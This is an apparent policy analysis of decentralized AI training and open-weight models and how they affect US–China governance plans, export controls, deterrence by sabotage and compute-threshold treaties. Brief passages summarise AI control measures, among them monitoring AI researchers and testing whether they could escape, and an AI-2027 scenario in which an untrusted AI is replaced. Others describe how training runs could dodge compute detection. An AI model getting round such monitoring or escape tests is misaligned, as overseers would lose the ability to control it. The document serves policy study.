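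Chinese chips will not fill the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. One bottleneck is *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese buyers also compete with everyone else for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

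### Why final runs understate the lead

Comparing training runs leaves out most of how the leading labs use their compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference for its users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, and Epoch AI sees a similar pattern at other labs.

These experiments justify the cost of the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure its method is right before committing to a large and expensive run. Marin could use only about 1% of its full run's compute on smaller trial models. A rich lab can test many more ideas, and on larger models, so it is more likely to notice an improvement that appears only in big models.

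A network that trained a frontier model would also need chips to run it. If it used its training chips, it would have fewer left for training the next model. If commercial hosts ran the model instead, the network would again depend on companies that a government can direct. Labs with paying customers have an advantage because revenue from inference pays for more chips.

AI may widen the gap further by doing more of the research. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. That pace can't last, because a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase, and the figure doesn't show how much the researchers discover with the agents. But agents that run thousands of experiments need a lot of compute, and a lab can keep the results to itself. If the leading labs do that, their algorithms could improve faster than the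 public ones, and outsiders would fall further behind even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same.

### Reaching a fixed level

Better algorithms do little to help outsiders match the frontier. If everyone learns to train a model with a third of the compute, the leaders can use the saving as well, and the ratio between the two sides stays the same. It is different when the goal is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to find serious software flaws or to do a certain kind of office work. That level does not move, and the compute it takes keeps falling. If outsiders' compute grows by a factor of r each year and algorithms improve threefold, the time to reach a fixed level is

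t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(3r)

The table applies both formulas to a thousandfold gap, roughly the distance between Covenant-72B and Grok 4.

| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Years to match a frontier that grows 5× a year | Years to reach Grok 4's level |
|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5× | Never | 2.6 |
| 2× | Never | 3.9 |
| None | Never | 6.3 |

A decentralized network that grew no faster than the frontier could train a model as good as Grok 4 by late 2028, though it would never catch up with the frontier. If it grew only 2× a year, it would reach that level in early 2030. The lower efficiency of decentralized training would add little delay. At 5× growth, a network that needed six times as much compute as a single cluster would take about eight months longer.

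The rate of algorithmic progress matters more and is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from twofold to sixfold a year. For a network that did not grow at all, that means anywhere from four to ten years. The estimate is also based largely on companies with the staff and data to use each new method, so outsiders may improve more slowly, especially in post-training.

The compute needed to approach the frontier can fall quickly for a capable follower such as Moonshot. Its Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with only about twice as much training compute as Marin's largest model and slightly less than Apertus used. A collective with the same chips would probably have done worse, since it would have had fewer engineers and less data. But a lack of chips alone no longer prevents a collective from training a model at the level of the 2025 frontier.

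Many companies will pass any fixed level of training compute before decentralized runs do. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On current trends, it expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in the middle of 2029, more than four years after Grok 3.

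The public will therefore usually get a given capability first from published weights, often within months. Decentralized training and collectives matter most if companies stop publishing. Outsiders could then keep improving the last open models. By about 2029 they could probably also train their own models at the level of the 2025 frontier, if enough people kept lending, renting or donating chips. They would be about four years behind the frontier, compared with a few months today.

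## What happens to plans built on a race between two states

Published weights are already a problem for governance plans that assume a race between the United States and China, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Decentralized training would leave outsiders about four years behind, so it would become a serious problem only if it grew much faster than it has recently.

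The leading state in such a race could keep its lead and use the extra time for safety work, block its rival from getting chips, or gather its researchers into one national project. The two states could also threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or negotiate an agreement. Each plan needs governments to control something different, so the plans would not all fail together.

### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

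A state that is far enough ahead can slow down when its AI systems become dangerous without losing its lead. In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the American project slows down to replace an AI it no longer trusts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. It does not report any view on what the labs should do with that lead.

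Careful supervision takes time and computing power. To supervise a large number of AI systems doing AI research, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), developers would have to keep the systems cut off from the internet, monitor them, and repeatedly test whether they could escape. These tests use compute that could have gone into making the next model. Thorough human review slows developers down even more, because the systems can go only as fast as the people checking their work.

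The plan assumes that only the rival state could overtake the leader. If open-weight models can also catch up, then

usable time = the shorter of (lead over the rival state) and (lead over the best open-weight model)

Each lead is the time until the other side matches the leader's best current model. The two leads are almost the same today because the best open models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data up to May, the strongest Chinese model was the open-weight Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, released three weeks earlier, had 149.1. In Raschka's index for 3 December, the lead is about three months over Kimi K3.1 Pro and six over Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. The table shows how the usable time, in months, would change with different policies, based on these figures.

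| Case | Lead over China | Lead over the best open-weight model | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese companies stop publishing, and American ones continue | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The United States gets two years ahead of China, and American companies continue publishing | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| No company publishes, and outsiders pool their chips | 3 | About 48 | 3 |

The United States would gain no time by ending open releases unless it also pulled further ahead of China, and it would gain only three months by pulling ahead if American companies kept publishing models like Ergo, as the US government wants. The two-year lead is only an example, and the 48 months come from a projection of compute, not from test results.

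Estimates from different tests or periods should not be combined. In cybersecurity, for example, open models were six to seven months behind in October. Someone who compared that with the three-month lead over China might conclude that Chinese models were well ahead of open ones, even though the best open models in both estimates are Chinese.

Neither lead includes the time that labs keep finished models to themselves. Counting that time could more than double the lead over open models, though safety tests already take up some of it. The lead over China would be somewhat shorter, because the Chinese government could use a Chinese company's model before the company published it.

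The leader can also make a short lead last longer by slowing down only a little. Suppose that followers keep their usual pace and the leader moves at a fraction s of it. The followers then catch up after

lead ÷ (1 − s)

A leader three months ahead could stop work for three months before its followers caught up, or work at half speed for six. If safety measures slowed it by only a tenth, it could continue them for two and a half years. Followers also learn from the leader's products, so they would probably slow down somewhat if it stopped releasing better ones.

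Defenders of the plan can also argue that three months may be a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully automated AI research might fit ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, even if followers sped up just as much three months later. If followers lacked the chips to speed up, the lead would grow. This is a strong argument that a short lead has military or economic value, but a weaker argument that it allows for caution, because people would still have only three months to check the work. AI systems could do more of the safety research, but the leader would have to trust them first.

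Decentralized training barely affects this plan. It would limit the usable time only if China and every company that publishes weights were more than four years behind.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on the assumption that whoever has the most chips will have the best AI. Hendrycks and colleagues support this assumption with studies that found a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. They propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and recording where each chip is.

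The latest American rule on chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a statement from the Commerce Department, says the rule should stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by using chips in other countries over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more compute than roughly 750 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for many American buyers.

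The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's controls on model weights, which had never covered published weights. The chip controls cannot stop anyone from downloading a model that someone else trained, so a Chinese company that cannot buy the newest American chips can still download Ergo.

Export controls would still limit how much a country can do with a downloaded model. Running even one copy of Kimi K3 takes a large server, and a company running thousands of AI agents at once needs many such servers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend on how many chips a country can run its AI on, as well as on how capable the AI is. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so it could run the same open model at a much larger scale.

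The controls may also slow the development of frontier open models. If the White House is right that Moonshot has relied on banned Nvidia chips, and the new rule works, the company's next model will probably come out later or be weaker, and people everywhere will have to wait longer for a good open model. This depends on Chinese companies remaining the best open-weight developers, because American ones can buy all the chips they can afford.

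It is less clear how long the effect would last. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to make its own chips. He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators expected further curbs to push the country towards self-sufficiency. Both could be right, since controls can hold China back for years and also give it a reason to build an industry that eventually makes the controls useless.

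Decentralized training could get around the rule more directly. Chip owners in Europe or America could train a model together and publish it without any Chinese customers, and people in China could then download it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list. That would stop people from secretly building a large cluster, but Covenant-72B's participants exchanged files through a storage company rather than connecting their chips directly.

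Chips that needed permission to train would be a bigger obstacle, but a chip restricted to inference could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning. For now, decentralized networks are too small to matter much to China.

### A single national project

Some Americans want the government to gather the country's best researchers and chips in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose this, attribute the idea to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They describe the government using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send chips to a compound in the desert. In a less popular version, many countries would run the project together.

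The national version assumes that one government alone can have the most advanced AI. With today's three-month lag, that monopoly would be very short, but the project would change the lag.

It would start with a large gain in compute. In December 2025, the five largest American labs together used about 3.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. At the frontier's usual fivefold growth a year, the time it would take to grow by that factor is

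ln(3.6) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.8 years

Pooling the chips would therefore give the project a one-time gain equal to nearly ten months of growth. Added to the current lag of open models, that would put the project about a year ahead of the best open model, if ability rose in line with compute. Companies would also have to stop serving many of their customers.

Secrecy would lengthen the lag further. If the government kept the best American models inside the project, Chinese developers could no longer distil them or see which new methods had worked. A national project could therefore lengthen the lag more than any of the other four plans. But its ideas would be hard to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues report that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and drive away much of this talent.

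Supporters could reply that a year is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the first state to automate AI research might keep its advantage for years, or even indefinitely. That state could use its advantage to build defences before open models caught up. But this would require a very fast breakthrough and a rival that did nothing to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would be more likely to attack the compound, which satellites could easily see, than to do nothing.

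A large decentralized network would also weaken the monopoly, because American law cannot force chip owners in other countries to hand over their machines. Researchers who refused to join the project could work for a research collective like Marin instead, if someone gave them the chips.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. If a state seemed about to gain complete dominance through AI, or to lose control of its AI systems, rivals would disable its project.

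Rival states would start by spying. They would then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they might bomb the site or threaten something else that the target state valued. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

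Such a threat needs a target. The attacker has to know where a project is and be able to set it back, and there has to be an owner who will give way to avoid the damage. Published weights and decentralized training can remove either the place or the owner:

| Kind of development | Where could an attacker strike? | Who could the attacker threaten? |
|---|---|---|
| One large data centre | The site | Its owner and the owner's government |
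| Multi-site training | Several sites, though the run may survive the loss of some | Its owner and the owner's government |
| Open-weight model | The developer's site, before publication | The developer and its government, before publication |
| Decentralized training | Many small sites that change during the run | Many owners, in several countries |

Once Moonshot has published a model, destroying its data centres may delay the next one but will not remove the copies others have downloaded. To stop the model from spreading, rivals would have to act before its release, when it might look like an ordinary commercial product. Secret sabotage could also backfire. If American agents planted a hidden fault in a Chinese model and nobody noticed, American companies that build on its weights would copy the fault into their own products.

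Attacking a decentralized run would be harder still. Covenant's participants came and went throughout its run, so an attacker who disabled half of them would have slowed it but probably not ended it. Some participants might live in the attacker's own country. Retaliation would also be difficult, because no single participant can be held responsible for the model, and a government may not know that its citizens are taking part.

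But today's networks have other weak points. A government could have pressured Covenant's storage company, or joined the run to sabotage it. These options might disrupt a run, but they would not give a government anyone to bargain with.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their deterrent threat at states racing towards superintelligence, which would still need enormous sites. Even someone who downloaded a very capable model would need a great many chips to copy the kind of project they fear most, with 10,000 AI researchers working around the clock. They would use different measures against smaller groups, and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. They think publishing such a model might be more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal it. Their deterrence plan therefore depends on governments also controlling releases, which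 Beijing and Washington could do at present.

Deterrence would also give others time to catch up. Suppose threats of sabotage froze the frontier at its December 2026 level. If open-weight developers kept going, they might reach that level within months, though without new models to learn from. To go further, they would need larger sites and would become targets themselves.

A decentralized network would take longer. If the largest runs of December 2026 use ten thousand times as much compute as Covenant did, and decentralized runs grow fivefold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the network would reach the frozen level after

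ln(10,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 3.4 years

Progress in algorithms would probably slow too, since the leading labs do much of the research. This estimate is therefore more likely to be too short than too long. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades. They would use the time to agree on inspections, protect power grids and water systems, and stockpile protective equipment for pandemics.

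### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could also agree to limit the most dangerous AI, but their talks in 2026 have been much more modest. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and that talks set for September would be the first official dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

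At the White House in September, the two leaders agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits regularly and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called them an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents the two sides would report or what they would tell each other.

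*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But they remained far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

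None of these measures limits what companies may train or publish. A stronger bargain would depend on the two governments being able to bind everyone near the frontier. They roughly can today, since every leading open-weight developer is under the law of one or the other. A treaty between them could therefore achieve much of what a global one would, at least for a while.

An agreement between the United States and China might not keep working, because it would not bind a company or public consortium in a third country. If American and Chinese companies could no longer publish models, a developer elsewhere could win many users by publishing a good one. Public supercomputers like Switzerland's already supply enough compute for a skilled team to reach roughly the level of the 2025 frontier. The two governments might keep the newest models from the public and still fail to stop other countries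 from publishing models dangerous enough to worry them.

The United States and China would still have some influence over those countries. The United States can refuse them chips, as its new licence rules for Malaysia and Brazil show. Beijing might have more to lose. Asia Times reports that China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, most of them in the developing world, and some of those partners may expect to keep getting free Chinese models.

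Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would do much to restrain even its first two signatories. Armies want the dangerous abilities the treaty would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret unless it could check. This is a serious objection to a general halt, but a weaker one to a ban on publishing models, because any breach would be public and the other government would soon notice it.

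Decentralized training would be a harder problem for the two governments than a Swiss or Brazilian company. They could pressure a company's home government to join the treaty, but a network has no home government, so they would have to act against chip owners, storage companies and token exchanges in many countries. While the training runs remain small, the two governments could probably safely ignore them.

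The incident channel would become more useful if capability spread. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, and that a state might retaliate against the wrong country. If someone in a third country used a downloaded model to attack an American power grid, Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and share what it knew. Washington might not believe it, but would at least have a reason to investigate before striking back.

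### Which parts of the plans survive

| Plan | Who is assumed to hold the frontier | What breaks it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead and spending it on safety | One state's companies, with a rival state close behind | Open-weight models a few months behind, including those from the leader's own companies | A short pause, or a slight slowdown that lasts much longer |
| Export controls on chips | Whoever has the most advanced chips | Anyone can download a model trained on someone else's chips | Limits on how widely a country can use a model and how fast it can train the next one |
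| A single national project | One government | Open-weight models that catch up before the project gains a lasting advantage | A one-time gain in compute, and less for followers to copy |
| Deterrence by threat of sabotage | A few states with large, visible sites | Weights that are already public, or a large run with many owners | Threats against giant sites, and against developers before they publish |
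| A bargain between Washington and Beijing | Two governments and the companies under their law | A strong open-weight developer in a third country, or a large decentralized run | Control over today's leading open-weight developers, and a channel for reporting incidents |

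## What happens to rules and treaties that count computing power

An AI safety law or a treaty between Washington and Beijing would need something that inspectors could measure. Legislators and treaty drafters have mostly chosen the compute used to train a model. They set a threshold in FLOP, and either impose extra duties on developers that train models above it or prohibit such training.

### Why regulators count compute

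Regulators would rather limit what a model can do than the computing power used to train it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would have preferred to limit abilities in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate a training run's compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of text.

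Compute is also easier to control than the other things that go into a model. People can copy data, code and weights almost for free, whereas training takes physical equipment that draws a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that governments can also deny people advanced chips and count the operations the chips perform. The chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC uses, according to *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) short version of the draft treaty. Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

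Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, nobody could hide SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million. Marin's cluster of about 1,900 would have been a borderline case if the team had wanted to hide it. A typical participant in the Covenant run, with about 20, would have been very hard to find.

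### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety tests, steps to reduce risk, and reports of serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
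| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | A ban | Proposal only |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, gives the details of the two American rules. The draft treaty also has a lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, above which a run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is yet willing to sign it.

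The EU's threshold is backed by the strongest enforcement powers. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and it can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or impact. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

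European governments have argued about the threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the presumption. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass it.

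No decentralized run or research collective has reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed the treaty inspectors' approval but is below every other threshold for a general model. Marin's model and Apertus would have broken the treaty's ban. If the computing power used in decentralized runs grows fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a run will pass the EU's threshold in early 2028.

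Compute thresholds already miss some capable models that were trained efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with under a tenth of the compute, so GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold and K2.5 is below it. To cover K2.5, the Commission would have to use its power to judge a model by its abilities. Distillation makes the problem worse, because counting only the compute used to train the new model leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from.

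As training methods improve, the models that fall below a fixed threshold also become more capable every year. Raising the threshold would exempt companies whose models have become ordinary, but also more of the efficient models. Lowering it would cover the efficient models, along with a growing number of universities and small firms.

The same problem affects the treaty's limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues would require owners to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. If methods improve threefold a year, keeping the same grip on capability means cutting that limit threefold a year as well. It would fall to a single H100 after

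ln(16) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, especially decentralized training. This restriction is one of the treaty's most intrusive parts, and it would be hard to enforce because Google and others have already published the main methods.

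### Finding a run, its owner and its off switch

Kryś and colleagues argue that dispersed training makes it harder for a government to detect a run, hold someone responsible for it and shut it down. How much harder depends on whether the run has a single owner.

When a developer trains a model across several sites, the EU counts the compute from all of them, and the developer has the same duties as if it had used one site. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that governments could fairly easily track the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies able to train this way. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and linking big sites with new fibre would require visible construction work.

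The owner might still lie, and Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Outsiders can roughly check the figures for one huge site by estimating its capacity from its cooling equipment, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's data centre in Horinger. This is harder when the computing is spread across many smaller sites, although the company's chip purchases still limit how much it could have used. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it, which Ansari compares to splitting up cash deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information about their customers.

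A decentralized run is harder to detect because no participant needs a conspicuous building. Electricity records can reveal heavy computing but cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Ansari found no systematic tests against people trying to hide their work, and accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers. Rahman concludes from a modelling study that developers could exceed some existing and proposed thresholds without any single large site.

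The draft treaty would already forbid this because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Covenant's participants would have had to move their machines into monitored facilities, but enforcing this would be difficult because the machines would be hard to find.

Once a government knows about a training run, it needs someone to hold responsible. Covenant AI organised and announced Covenant-72B, so a regulator could have asked it for documents and incident reports. Responsibility for Teutonic's model is less clear, because the model came out of a competition with 203 successive winners, who trained on their own hardware. The EU would count the compute from the whole chain, but perhaps nobody knows the total. The last winner did only a small part of the work, and the organiser did not do the training. A fine based on turnover would also have little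 effect on a network with no turnover.

Shutting down a decentralized run may take several orders instead of one. A government could have interrupted Covenant's run through its storage company or its leading validator. But the subnets restarted after Covenant AI left, which suggests that an order to the organiser alone might only delay a run. The true peer-to-peer network that Kryś and colleagues describe would be the hardest to shut down, but no project has built one yet.

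| Arrangement | How a government could find it | Who would answer for it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | Power use, cooling equipment and satellite images | The developer | The developer or the site's operator |
| Multi-site training | Chip purchases, cloud records and new fibre | The developer | The developer |
| Decentralized training with an organiser | The organiser's own announcements | The organiser | The organiser or its suppliers, though others may restart it |
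| Decentralized training without an organiser | Public code and recruitment, if there is any | Perhaps only individual participants | No single person or company |

### Remedies based on chips and reporting

Rules that depend on finding the buildings where models are trained work less well when training is spread across many places, so some researchers would apply the rules to the chips instead. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates how close twenty ways of doing or supporting this are to use. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, inspections and export controls. The tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on each chip and proof of how someone trained a model, still require years of research.

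On dispersed training, Ansari largely repeats Kryś and colleagues, so the survey does not independently support their argument. Ansari adds that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if dispersed training keeps scaling. Counters on chips would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. Had work begun in April 2026, they would have been widespread between late 2031 and 2034, perhaps just in time.

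A simpler tool that could come sooner would check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers together can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could answer. This would help enforce export controls and would work on a chip in a small office as well as in a huge data centre, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

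Limits on the speed of connections between chips look less promising, because new training methods need much less communication. Switching off unlicensed chips remotely would be more powerful, but countries that import chips would probably object to letting a foreign government do this.

Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and a duty to register clusters by their memory as well as their speed. Two machines that calculate equally fast may differ greatly in memory, which affects the size of model they can train. Forensic accountants could follow the money spent on chips, electricity and participants' pay. Tracing payments might work well for Bittensor, whose ledger is public, though the accountants would still have to connect accounts to people.

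Whistleblowing is the furthest along. The EU's AI Office now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, Yicai, 2026). The draft treaty would protect informants too. Such channels are most useful against a company that hides a run from the authorities, because many of its engineers would have to keep the secret. They help less with an open network, which announces its runs anyway, unless an insider knows who is behind an anonymous account.

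### Models that are already public

A threshold on training compute does nothing about a model that anyone can already download, even if its developer trained it in one building and reported every FLOP. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot recall private copies.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this in their treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. The treaty would let people keep using those models and ban only further training above 10²³ FLOP. That limit would prevent large improvements but not modest ones. Ansari reports that adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. For Kimi K2.5, 1% of the training compute is about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty would allow training on that scale if inspectors approved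 it, but the inspectors would first have to know about it.

The limit on clusters would do more, because it would put most of the chips needed to run models at scale into monitored facilities. It would still allow some use. The working installation of Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s is just within the limit, because an H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast.

The treaty's main purpose is to prevent the training of dangerous models. Scher and colleagues warn that once running a model can by itself cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control inference as well, which is much more intrusive. No published model is known to be that dangerous, but a treaty signed now would be too late to keep GLM-5.3's hacking ability from the public. Published weights have already weakened compute rules, and dispersed training may weaken them further in a few years.

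### Public networks and concentrated chip making

Supporters of compute rules can reply that decentralized projects operate openly. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors. These companies are publicly known and publish their results, so a regulator can find them without satellite images.

Decentralized projects also have good reason to work in public. A network that relies on strangers' chips has to tell strangers how to join, and one that pays in tokens needs investors to know about it. A group that kept its training run secret would have to buy or rent all the chips itself, at great expense, and purchase records, bank transfers and informants are good ways to find a single hidden owner. A decentralized project would therefore struggle to stay secret while using many outside contributors.

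Publicity helps governments find a training run more than it helps them stop it. Covenant's participants did not have to apply to join, so a government that read about the run in the organisers' newsletter might still not have known where most of the chips were.

Governments could also track the chips themselves, all of which come from a few factories. They could register each chip there and record every sale, and the register would cover a chip in a spare room as well as one in Colossus 2. Dispersed training wastes compute, so a decentralized run would need more chips than a single site and leave more of them to trace. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would mean controlling distributed computing in general. But for now only specialised chips can train frontier models in a reasonable time, so the controls would not need to cover ordinary computers.

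Reinforcement learning may weaken Heim and Pilz's reassurance, because it needs less communication between chips. Transformer notes that companies might then not need the large sites or new fibre that governments can see. But this affects where the chips can be located more than who can afford them. The spread of chip making would be a greater threat to a register. If China built up its own chip industry and stayed outside the scheme, the register would not include its chips, though Huawei's output is still much smaller than Nvidia's.

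A register of new chips would also miss the ones companies have already sold. Production is growing so fast that these will soon be a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They want governments to track down the old chips too. Sales figures support their argument, since even 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would come to 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a hundred times what Marin used.

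## Whether dispersed development would be safer, and what could govern it

Some researchers and companies fear a few powerful owners of frontier AI more than many careless users, so they would welcome a future in which governments could not control it. Their opponents consider careless users the greater danger. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns open-weight models, since nobody has yet used decentralized training to produce a model close to the frontier.

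### Arguments for spreading the strongest models

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Lambert listed the reasons people want open models, including the question "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" If only one company or government had the strongest AI, it could use that AI to dominate everyone else, who would have no comparable tools to resist. Vitalik Buterin's objection to *AI 2027* rests on a similar worry, since in that story only the leader's AI becomes much more powerful.

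Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares AI to the early web, when one company tried to control how people got online and an open community stopped it. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also describes people who already depend on owning their models. One is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The language has almost no commercial market, so the broadcaster could not have rented one. This is a good argument for letting people own modest models, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the strongest ones.

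Critics can reply that publishing weights spreads models more evenly than power, since a few companies still own most of the chips and decide what to publish. But those companies can't take published models away from people who already have them, and that protection is much of what Lambert and Mozilla want.

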